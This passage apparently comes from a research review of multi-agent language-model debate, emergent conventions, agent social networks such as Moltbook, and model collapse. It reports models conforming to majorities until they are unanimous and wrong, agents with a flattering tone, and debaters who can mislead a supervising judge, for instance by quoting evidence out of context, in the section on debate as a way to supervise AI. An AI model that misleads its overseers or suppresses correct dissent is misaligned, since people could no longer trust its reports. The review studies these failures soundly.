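Most of that improvement may have come from the training as a whole rather than the reward for accurate confidence. Llama scored 35.0% when Zhu and colleagues gave it diverse first answers and trained it to combine answers without that reward. On the full MMLU, adding the reward to this version raised each model's score by between one and two points.

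#### Training for critique

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, challenge the assumption that an agent learns only how many peers gave each answer. In their theory, an agent also forms its own critique of the discussion, which adds weight to one of the answers. Suppose the agent with three right balls and two wrong ones reads one peer's answer, then adds another ball based on its own critique. If the critique favours the right answer 90% of the time, the expected belief is (3 + 0.6 + 0.9)/7, or 0.643. If it favours the right answer 60% of the time, the expected belief stays at 0.6. Critique therefore helps only if it is more accurate than the agent's existing belief.

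In the urn model, the benefit shrinks over time because each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills. The agents also become more alike, so voting helps less. Liu and colleagues expect debates to improve early and then level off or decline, and this happened on three of their four maths tests.

One study trained models to solve maths problems, then showed them two of their own conflicting solutions and rewarded them for reaching the right answer. With an ordinarily trained Qwen3-8B, five agents averaged 54.2% by voting on their first answers and 53.6% after one round of debate, a loss of 0.6 points. With the new training, voting scored 56.7% and debate 61.6%, a gain of 4.9 points.

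This is probably the best evidence that debate itself can help, because the vote and the debate used the same trained model. But the average depends heavily on two competition tests of only 30 problems each. On MATH500, by far the largest of the four tests, debate added only 0.2 points.

The agents received no outside information during the debates, but they had been trained with an answer key. In training they learned which of their solutions to trust, and they could later use that skill without the key. This method suits subjects such as maths, where right answers are plentiful and easy to check. It is less clear how to train a good critic of legal or political arguments.

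### Right answers with weaker support

All of these comparisons measure accuracy, not how the group reached its answers. *The Confident Liar* (2026) notes that most earlier research on debate did the same. Under Shin's theorem, a closed debate can't be expected to gain information about its evidence. Shin also tested how well the agents' reasoning used that evidence.

The main experiment used GPT-4o and 300 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with passages from research abstracts. A model split the reasoning behind each answer into single statements. Other software looked for a passage that supported each statement and gave more credit when the two were close in meaning. A statement with no support scored zero. The average over all statements is Shin's Supported Faithfulness Score, which runs from 0 to 1.

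Without debate, GPT-4o judged 58.8% of the claims correctly and scored 0.349 for support. With a debate method called DebateCV, accuracy fell by roughly seven points to about 52%, which is 88% of the level without debate. The support score fell by 43%, to about 0.200.

In another version, agents debated and took a majority vote, and the support score fell to 0.006. We can learn very little from this drop, because the output was a verdict of about 30 characters with no reasoning to score.

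Shin proposes replacing argument with questions. One agent answers, a second writes questions about statements that seem weakly supported, and a third searches the passages for answers. If the third agent finds no support, it removes or qualifies the statement. With this method, the support score was 0.343, or 98% of the level without debate.

Going back to the evidence explains only part of this recovery. A closed version, in which a model questioned its own reasoning without consulting the passages again, scored 0.308, so about three-quarters of the improvement over DebateCV came without going back to the evidence. A debate in which agents could retrieve documents still scored about 40% below the level without debate, so access to evidence does little good if the agents don't use it to check what they say.

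The score also favours Shin's own method, because removing statements that the passages don't support will almost certainly raise a score that measures how well the passages support the rest. On FActScore, an older measure of whether individual statements are true, one of the debate methods scored far higher than the answers without debate (0.59 to 0.32). Shin reasonably argues that true statements can still be unsupported by the evidence at hand, but a reader who mainly wants true statements might prefer the debate.

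When Shin asked human raters to judge how faithful the reasoning was to the evidence, they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. Shin designed the theory, the score and the remedy, so an independent test with a different score would be particularly useful.

Shin repeated parts of the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got similar results for the majority-vote debate and the remedy. A larger test used 1,000 claims from FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia. The support score of the majority-vote debate again fell almost to zero. Because the remedy in this test used evidence that the model itself had written, the test can't show whether consulting real sources restores support.

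*Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a much more open fact-checking debate, in which one agent uses a document collection, another uses a search engine, and both can look for more evidence as the debate continues. If they disagree, the system tends to prefer the answer that matches its retrieved documents more closely over several rounds. In one case, about the first ascent of Obispo, the agents initially found too little evidence but later retrieved support for the claim, which they could not have done in a closed debate.

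### What agreement between models is worth

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models and found that they often gave the same wrong answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such shared errors affect a panel.

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors, across all pairs of models, was 0.391. By the standard formula for correlated votes, the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent voters.

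The panel of models was right 72.0% of the time, while its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On a similar set of questions, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for its best member.

Even unanimity was much less reliable than it looked. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Nine independent voters who all agreed would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

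Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was a majority opinion. If so, the models still shared an interpretation that most people didn't. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Debate makes agreement between models even less informative. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, the models were unanimous 39.5% of the time before debating and 95.2% after one round, but their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

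When models changed their verdicts, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority they had been shown. To see whether the arguments had persuaded them, Shu repeated the first round without some or all of the discussion:

- Asking the models to reconsider, without showing them any other answers, produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity.
- Showing them the other models' verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5%.
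- Showing them random verdicts with standard justifications produced 69%, and the models mostly moved towards whichever verdict the random majority favoured.

The models' arguments raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than their verdicts alone. Much of the agreement didn't require a conversation, since the models became more alike after just a second look. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* also studied the pressure to agree, using logic puzzles, and found that majorities suppressed independent corrections, according to Shu.

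The debate removed useful disagreement. Before it, at least one model had dissented on two-thirds of the programs that the panel eventually got wrong. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one model's vote with the result of running the program on some test cases. Before the debate, this corrected the panel in 8 of 2,037 trials, all involving just two programs. After the debate, it never changed the panel's verdict, because no single vote could overturn such large majorities.

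These figures probably describe easier programs than usual, because Shu dropped any program for which a model gave an unreadable answer, and unreadable answers were much more common when the models disagreed. The sudden agreement still appeared when Shu left out the model that gave most of the unreadable answers. It is therefore safer to run an outside check, such as a code test, before the models see each other's answers.

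### Debate as a way to supervise AI

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different kind of debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that this lets people supervise models that know more than they do. For example, someone who couldn't find a mistake in a long financial report might recognise it once a debater pointed to the line.

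The neutral result doesn't apply directly to these debates. The debaters aren't supposed to adopt each other's answers, so their beliefs don't drift around a common average. The judge's belief can also improve a great deal, because the debaters may know things the judge doesn't. Their arguments are an outside source for the judge, even if the debaters learn nothing new. Shu cites 2024 work by Khan and colleagues as evidence that persuasion can help when the debaters are strong.

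Shin considers the theorem on closed debate a challenge to proposals for supervising models through debate. That seems too broad, because the theorem limits what the debate's output can contain about the evidence given at the start, while the purpose of supervision by debate is to get more of that information to a judge. A judge who can check the source isn't limited to what the debaters say. Shin's experiments raise the more practical concern that arguments can sound convincing without much support from the evidence, which is dangerous for a judge who only reads the transcript.

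*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a prompt that tells two debaters to defend opposite judgements of a model's answer, and asks for verified quotations from the task and tests that would settle the dispute. A false quotation is easy to catch, but a debater can still mislead with a genuine one by leaving out the sentence that follows it.

In the same prompt, the debaters are also told to accept each other's valid points and "converge to the best-supported conclusion". Converging is a different aim from defending a side. If one debater concedes too easily, the judge doesn't see the best case for its side. Ko and Geiping's agents sometimes drifted from positions they had been told to defend, so debaters could concede too easily even without an instruction to converge.

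Shared errors would remain a problem even if the debaters never changed their positions. Two copies of one model may overlook the same flaw, and so may a judge from the same model family. A person has a better chance of noticing it, especially with access to the original evidence, but only if it is a kind of flaw that people can recognise.

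## Large populations of agents and the Moltbook network

The models in Shu's debates became almost unanimous without becoming more accurate. In other studies, large groups of agents still reached agreement when choosing between meaningless options with no right answer. On social networks built for agents, where nobody sets a task, tens of thousands of agents have mostly posted without engaging with what others said.

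### The naming game

Researchers have long used the naming game to study how a group can settle on a shared word when nobody is in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play it:

1. The software picks two agents at random from a group of 24.
2. Each agent chooses one of the same ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
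3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory, which holds its last five games, now includes both choices and the result.

Each agent is prompted to collect points, with no mention of a wider group. Even so, with three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by about round 15. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

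The letter spreads because agents tend to keep using a letter that has produced a match. In a version with only two letters, agents that matched in their first game almost always repeated their letter (99.4%), and agents that failed to match almost always switched (97.3%). A letter that gets slightly ahead by luck therefore produces more matches, and more agents adopt it.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all the letters work equally well. This was partly because single agents already had preferences. When the whole alphabet was available, they overwhelmingly preferred A, and the groups settled on A. But groups also developed preferences that single agents didn't show at the start. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M for the first time picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. By their third game they picked it 56.3% of the time,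 and groups settled on M more often than on Q.

The difference came from how the model reacted to its history. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout, it should have chosen Q just as often, but it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a group bias that can emerge when individual agents have none. Agents are unbiased on their first move, but a researcher could find the bias by giving a single model made-up histories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then used these tables to simulate whole populations. The simulations closely matched games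 between real models. The bias was already present in each model's reactions to past moves, and the group made it larger and visible.

Flint and colleagues found that groups could also reverse the preference of individual agents. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more leaned the other way. Models with nearly identical individual tendencies could also settle on opposite words in groups. Qwen and Phi groups chose "her", for example, while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his".

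Outcomes were also more predictable from run to run in larger groups. Single GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. Chance can determine the result in a small group, but it averages out as the group grows, so the result increasingly follows the model's bias. However, a few large Llama groups never agreed.

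Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups hold to a convention by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. In Llama 3 groups, committed agents needed to make up only 2% of the population, or one agent in 48, to overturn the weaker of two conventions. In one Llama 2 group, they needed 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. Comparable experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%. The committed agents never gave a reason for their choice of letter, which was arbitrary.

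Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its expected outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model following a memorised script would ignore what happened in the game, whereas these agents had to adapt to their partners' changing choices. Both could be partly right. Familiarity with the game might make agents more likely to look for a common letter, but it can't explain why the same model settled on different letters in different runs.

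### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the points as well. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options, assigned at random. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose again. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt contained no instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 under a slightly different title.

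Call the options A and B, and let *m* be A's lead as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents favour A and 20 favour B, *m* is 10/50, or 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The same equation describes how the atoms in a magnet line up with one another.

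If β is 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability. With a lead of 30 to 20, an agent chooses A 55% of the time if β is 0.5 and 77% of the time if β is 3. Since 60% of the group already favours A, the lead shrinks when β is 0.5 and grows when β is 3. A small lead grows only if β is above 1.

Complete agreement needs a stronger pull. In a unanimous group, an agent that chooses again still defects with probability 1/(1 + e^2β), which is roughly e^−2β. The expected number of defectors among *N* agents is below one only if β is above about (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If β were 2 in a group of 1,000, about 18 agents would defect each time everyone chose again.

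For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so there is a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A group of 150 Llama agents failed to agree and kept splitting until the resulting groups were small enough to stay together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The preprint's figure for how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from only one run.

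More capable models generally had higher limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, which reanalysed the experiment in August 2026, puts the correlation between these limits and MMLU exam scores at about 0.75. But ability can't fully explain the limits, because GPT-4o's was less than a tenth of that of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. The preprint also makes an exception to the rule for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities, although a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, quotes De Marzo as saying that all the models followed the same law.

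The reason β falls with group size is less clear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the fall to perception. Models followed a three-quarters majority at every group size tested, but they became worse at detecting a narrow lead in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation but found no major difference in simple counting tasks, so they linked the effect to the social nature of the prompt. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could count a list correctly when asked to and still miss a narrow lead when asked for an opinion.

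The experiment clearly shows that consensus alone is not evidence. The agents' starting opinions were random, so they carried no information about anything outside the group. By the data processing inequality, the final verdict carried none either, even if all 1,000 agents endorsed it. Someone who saw only the verdict might well take it as a strong recommendation.

Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, notes that the agents never had to resist a wrong majority. AlphaGalileo mentions a follow-up study by the same team, which found that groups could agree completely on a bad decision even when their members behaved well individually. If stronger models also follow majorities more closely, it becomes harder for any one of them to correct the errors they share.

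Conventions do create new facts, but only about the group itself. An agent could not have learned from any model's training data that this particular population would use M. Knowing this helps the agent coordinate with the others, much as a driver benefits from knowing which side of the road people use.

### Agents that drifted from a shared view

If agents follow majorities, a group that starts in agreement should keep its position or become more extreme. In *Unmasking Conversational Bias in AI Multiagent Systems* (2025, published in *PLOS One* in 2026), Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello gave agents the same position on a divisive topic and had them develop it over several turns. According to NERDS (2026), Aiello's research group, the agents often moved away from that position, frequently towards more liberal views.

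Standard tests of bias, which question one model at a time, did not detect this drift. Coppolillo and colleagues also measured how often a second agent changed its position after the first had done so. A single agent's change can turn a conversation that supports the original view into one that undermines it.

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) found both drift and polarisation when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents discussed questions such as whether AI should have human rights. In a weaker echo chamber, the agents tended to converge on one view. GPT-3.5 agents settled on "better not to give" AI such rights and GPT-4 agents on "absolutely must not give". In a stronger echo chamber, the agents more often split into opposing camps.

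The most likely explanation, as with drift between two models, is that the views training favours tend to resurface and the other agents then copy them. The language of the conversation also mattered in the 2024 study, where agents favoured doing a doctorate when they talked in English but were neutral in Japanese.

The agents in the conversations that Coppolillo and colleagues studied had no new evidence, so their new position was no better supported than the old one. A group of agents can leave one echo chamber and end up in another that their training favors.

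### Moltbook's stable average

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, and more than 150,000 registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, announced a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

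In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, which was everything visible on Moltbook up to February 8 except posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. They turned each post into an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each day. After the first few days, the daily averages were almost identical, but individual posts remained very different from one another.

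These two results are closely related because, if every embedding has length 1, the mean similarity between posts from two days equals the similarity of the two daily averages multiplied by the lengths of those averages. Posts that point in many directions largely cancel out, so their average is short. If both averages had length 0.4 and pointed in exactly the same direction, the mean similarity between posts would be only 0.16. The stable average therefore shows that the mix of subjects hardly changed, but it doesn't show that the agents agreed on anything.

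Li and colleagues also compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day. The similarity rose for about three days and then levelled off, so they did not find that topics kept narrowing. Twelve days may be too short to see the loss of variety that Lai and colleagues found over several weeks.

Individual agents seemed to take little from the site. Li and colleagues tested this in several ways:

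- They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed only modestly, in no common direction, and were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.
- They checked whether an agent's next ten posts were more like its popular posts than its unpopular ones. They were not, and shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same result.
- They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, its writing did not become more like the post it had commented on.
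- They published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts.

Some of these tests would miss real influence. One comment is a small part of what an agent reads and writes, so its effect could easily disappear in an average over 20 posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that much of the engagement was automated and that votes carried little information. If so, an agent could learn little from votes about what other agents value.

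*MoltNet* (2026), which analysed a month of activity by 148,000 agents, reached different results. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, moved away from their stated personas and adopted the customs of particular communities. Hostile early posts made later replies more hostile. Some of this is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, since an agent can post more often without changing its subject and can lose its original persona without becoming more like its neighbours. Their adoption of community customs is harder to reconcile with the idea that agents take nothing from each other. Those customs may affect the form of a post more than its content, or take longer than twelve days to develop.

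### Comments that could go anywhere

Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, looked more directly at whether agents respond to what they read. They collected 800,730 posts and about 3.5 million comments from the site's first three weeks. In a sample of about 50,000 comments, they compared the words in each comment with those in the post above it and in ten random posts. By this measure, 65% of comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post they appeared under.

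A relevant comment can use different words from the post, so Shekkizhar and Earle also used an embedding model to compare their meanings. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content words with the post, only 29% were clearly related to it in meaning. About 40% of all comments therefore seemed unrelated on both measures. Longer comments were more relevant, and most agents varied what they wrote from one post to the next.

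A model also classified 2,000 comments, labelling 28.0% as spam, 22.2% as off topic and 13.2% as substantive. These percentages don't describe the whole site, because Shekkizhar and Earle deliberately took three-quarters of the sample from comments with no measurable connection to their posts. They also report that by the 15th comment under a post, only 32.3% of a comment's words were new to the thread, and conclude that about two-thirds of its content had already appeared. This conclusion is too strong, because two comments can use the same words to make different points. The share of new words also falls in human discussions, but the study doesn't include any for comparison.

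The structure of the threads is clearer evidence. Only 5% of comments were replies to another comment, and the rest were direct replies to the post. When a conversation stops after one message, an agent can't correct another agent's mistake or build on its idea.

A few very active accounts also distort any analysis of the comments. In Li and colleagues' data, the two most active commenters wrote about 331,000 comments between them, or 18% of the total. In an unrelated study, *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) reports that four accounts at one point produced 32% of all comments and attributes this to coordinated bot farming. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

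### People behind the posts

Moltbook was always open to human input. A person sets up each agent and writes the files that describe its personality and instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the resulting agent to a programmable persona, although some owners leave much more to the agent than others. People can also tell an agent what to post. In the early weeks, a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

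Ning Li tried to work out which agents were acting on their own. Most used software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts it will make its posts less regular. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while three posts in quick succession followed by a day of silence give well over 1.

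Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Ning Li classifies the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest scored in between. None of the six phenomena that attracted the most attention, including the talk of consciousness and the hostility to humans, began with a clearly autonomous agent. An earlier version of the paper traces Crustafarianism to an account with very irregular timing. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions, which suggested posting about "something you helped your human with today".

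These percentages are rough. The site was offline for about 44 hours during the study, and a single long gap can greatly change an agent's score. If the calculation included the shutdown, an agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours would score about 1.6 and look human-influenced. The timing scores also had no significant connection with promotional language or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Ning Li argues that these measures capture different kinds of human involvement, but the lack of a connection might also mean that timing is a weak guide to it.

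The shutdown provides some support for the method. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. An owner who returns that quickly probably also intervenes often. Ning Li compares the 87.7% with 36.9% for all agents, but the newer analysis gives 54.8%, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

We don't know exactly how much of the activity on Moltbook involves humans, but their involvement limits what we can learn from the site about closed groups. The variety that Li and colleagues found could come from thousands of owners with different interests, and an agent whose owner chooses its subjects will seem unaffected by other agents. The evidence from Moltbook therefore doesn't contradict the semantic collapse in Kong and colleagues' closed conversations.

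*Form Without Function* reports that changes to the agents' instructions quickly altered how much they posted and how much spam appeared. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not change, which suggests that these came from the models rather than the instructions.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, an older network that resembles X, had less human involvement. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), people write a short description of each agent, and the platform then runs it without them. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. The agents had a memory of their past actions and could follow each other. They could also search the web, so this system was also open to outside information.

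Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones. Connected agents then seemed to grow more alike, with their similarity increasing about sixfold in a year. Meanwhile, their posts became less like the descriptions their creators had written. Connected agents among the 4,805 that never had a description also grew more alike, so the convergence didn't depend on similar starting instructions.

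This looks like influence, but it could also reflect a change across the whole platform. If Chirper.ai switched models, for example, or all its agents drifted towards the same topics, connected agents would become more alike without affecting each other. The most useful comparison would be with pairs of agents that started equally similar but never connected. Hashemi and Macy cautiously describe their result as evidence consistent with social influence.

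The agents also brought up subjects that were not prominent in their descriptions, including AI rights and the idea that the world is a simulation. "Yellowstone Park" became one of the most popular topics, but the agents gave it their own meaning, which Hashemi and Macy classify as a hallucination. A shared invention like this adds variety and may even become a convention, but it doesn't add information about the park.

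### Why laboratory groups agree and networks often don't

The laboratory experiments make it easy for agents to influence each other. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the other agents' choices are almost the only information in the prompt that could favour one option. In the naming game, an agent also loses points if it ignores its partners. On Moltbook, by contrast, an agent runs every few hours, sees a few of the day's tens of thousands of posts and can write about anything, with no penalty for ignoring what it has read.

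Memory strengthens this difference. An agent in the naming game sees its last five encounters every time it chooses. A Moltbook agent's personality file can return to its context whenever it wakes, while another agent's post may appear there only once. Chirper.ai is somewhere in between, since its agents had memory and lasting connections over a year, and they apparently did become more alike.

Laboratory and network studies also measure agreement differently, which may explain some of the contrast between their results. When two agents must choose between Q and M, they match half the time by chance, and complete agreement is easy to see. Agents that write freely could share several opinions even though the embeddings of their posts remain far apart.

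Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other in one experiment. Researchers could start with the naming game, then gradually add personalities, unrelated posts and free text until the group stops agreeing. They could also give agents on a copy of Moltbook a better memory of one another, without changing anything else, and see whether their posts converge.

Agents that ignore each other avoid some of the false confidence that conformity produces, but they also lose the main advantage of having many agents, which is sharing what each one knows. Moltbook's agents worked for thousands of different people, so some probably had information that others lacked. Because the agents rarely replied to each other, most of that information had little chance to spread.

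## Training models on text that models wrote

Agents' posts on a site like Moltbook can affect models that never visit it, because developers train new models on text from the web. Within a conversation, a repeated phrase influences later messages only while it stays in an agent's context or memory. The model's weights don't change, so the next conversation starts afresh. But if a developer trains a model on the transcript, the phrase becomes slightly more likely in every later conversation with that model.

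Developers sometimes train models on model-written text by accident, because they collect it along with human writing. This does much less damage if the original data stays in the training set. Other developers deliberately train models on the models' own answers. This often raises test scores for a few rounds, but without an outside check it can also make a model more confident in its mistakes.

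### How rare ideas disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described how models lose rare content and accuracy when each generation trains on text from the one before. They called this model collapse. It happens in steps:

1. A model writes a finite amount of text, and some rare content fails to appear in it by chance.
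2. The next model learns from this text, so it gives the missing content little or no probability.
3. That model writes the next dataset from a narrower range, and more content drops out.
4. Each model also fits its data imperfectly, and its successor learns the errors along with everything else.

Suppose an idea appears in 1 of the 100 items in a dataset. The chance that a new sample of 100 misses the idea completely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model copies the frequencies in its data exactly, nothing inside the loop can then bring the idea back. After two rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 53%.

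The idea can also appear several times by chance. Its average share across many runs stays at 1%, so the share is a martingale, like the beliefs in Choi and colleagues' model of debate. But each run stops only when one idea fills all 100 places. The 1% idea has a 1% chance of filling them and a 99% chance of vanishing.

A larger sample protects the 1% idea, but rarer ideas can still disappear. With 10,000 items, an idea with a share of one in 10,000 has the same 37% chance of being lost. Unlike in this example, an idea lost from a real language model's training data could reappear by accident, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence. But the data would contain no evidence of how common the idea should be.

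Under this theorem, models that learn only from fixed-size samples of their predecessors' output must lose variety. No theorem proves the same for closed conversations. Shumailov and colleagues also prove a version for bell curves. If each generation fits a curve to a sample from the previous curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero while the centre drifts. The final model therefore puts all its probability on one value, which may be far from the truth.

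To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia text and used each version's output to train the next. They measured each version's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Training on real text brought it down to 34. In later generations it was 20 to 28 points higher. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

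Later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Beam search probably exaggerated the increase in high-probability text, because it looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, which favours common phrasing from the start.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Error on unseen stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

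Their theory explains why, using the much simpler task of fitting a line to noisy points. After each fit, the line generates a new batch of points with fresh noise, and the next fit uses those. Counting the first fit's squared error as 1, the totals are:

| Data used in round *i* | Error added in round *i* | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | 1 | 100 |
| Only new data, but *i* times as much | 1/*i* | 5.2 |
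| The original data and every batch so far | 1/*i*² | 1.6 |

If each new batch is added to all the earlier data, the *i*-th batch is only one *i*-th of the total. Its noise moves the line one *i*-th as far, which adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. Using a larger synthetic dataset without the original data isn't enough, because the total error keeps growing, though slowly. The same was true of the language models.

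Accumulation limits the damage, but it doesn't make synthetic data useful. In the line-fitting example, using a hundred real batches instead of one would have cut the error to about a hundredth, whereas adding 99 synthetic batches to the one real batch raises it by 60%. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generated faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from its images.

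GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so even the "original" data in the language experiment came from models. The experiment therefore tests the value of keeping a fixed reference, not the value of human writing.

According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, while the review counts any decline in performance as models train on more AI-generated data.

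Besides chance, a model's own biases may shape what survives. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares self-training to experiments in which each person learns from the previous person's examples. In theory, such chains gradually come to reflect the learners' biases. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) tracked 17 features of a model's writing over eleven generations. Discourse markers, words such as "however" that link sentences, more than doubled, and hedging increased by 44%, while question marks fell by 92%. Over the same period, the model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1, so the text became more predictable to it, but perplexity does not measure whether the text is correct.

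### What a filter adds

Filtering out bad text before training can improve the results. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data worked much better than unfiltered data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

This is compatible with the data processing inequality if the filter has information that the generator lacks. For example, a model might write "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" equally often. If someone who has seen the bridge deletes the false sentences, the remaining text contains one bit of information about the bridge, even though that person wrote nothing. A filter that is just another copy of the model has no information of this kind to add.

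Filters can also remove too much. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a perfect filter could stabilise repeated training, but organisations that check synthetic data against their own narrow records speed up the loss of diversity. For instance, a hospital that treats few children might reject realistic records of childhood illness because they look unusual.

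### Several models and one shared store

In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated a web that fills up with model-written text. They began with a store of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, of which seven were positive, seven neutral and six negative. At each step, models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral each read a random half of the store and wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects, which was added to the store. After 60 steps, models had written nine-tenths of the store's 200 sentences.

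To measure convergence, Wang and colleagues had each model answer 40 times per step, averaged the embeddings of its answers, and combined the distances between the three averages into one number. That number fell from about 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers also became much more alike. In the first step, Llama mentioned a price of around $30,000 and an announcement from the Federal Reserve. By the end, all three models wrote nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, a growing user base and market volatility, with no figures.

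Instead of retraining their models, Wang and colleagues had them read from the store, which takes less compute. The experiment is therefore closer to semantic collapse than to model collapse. The store kept all its old posts, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating datasets did, yet the models still converged. The two results don't conflict, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping old data limited the models' error, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how much the models differed from each other.

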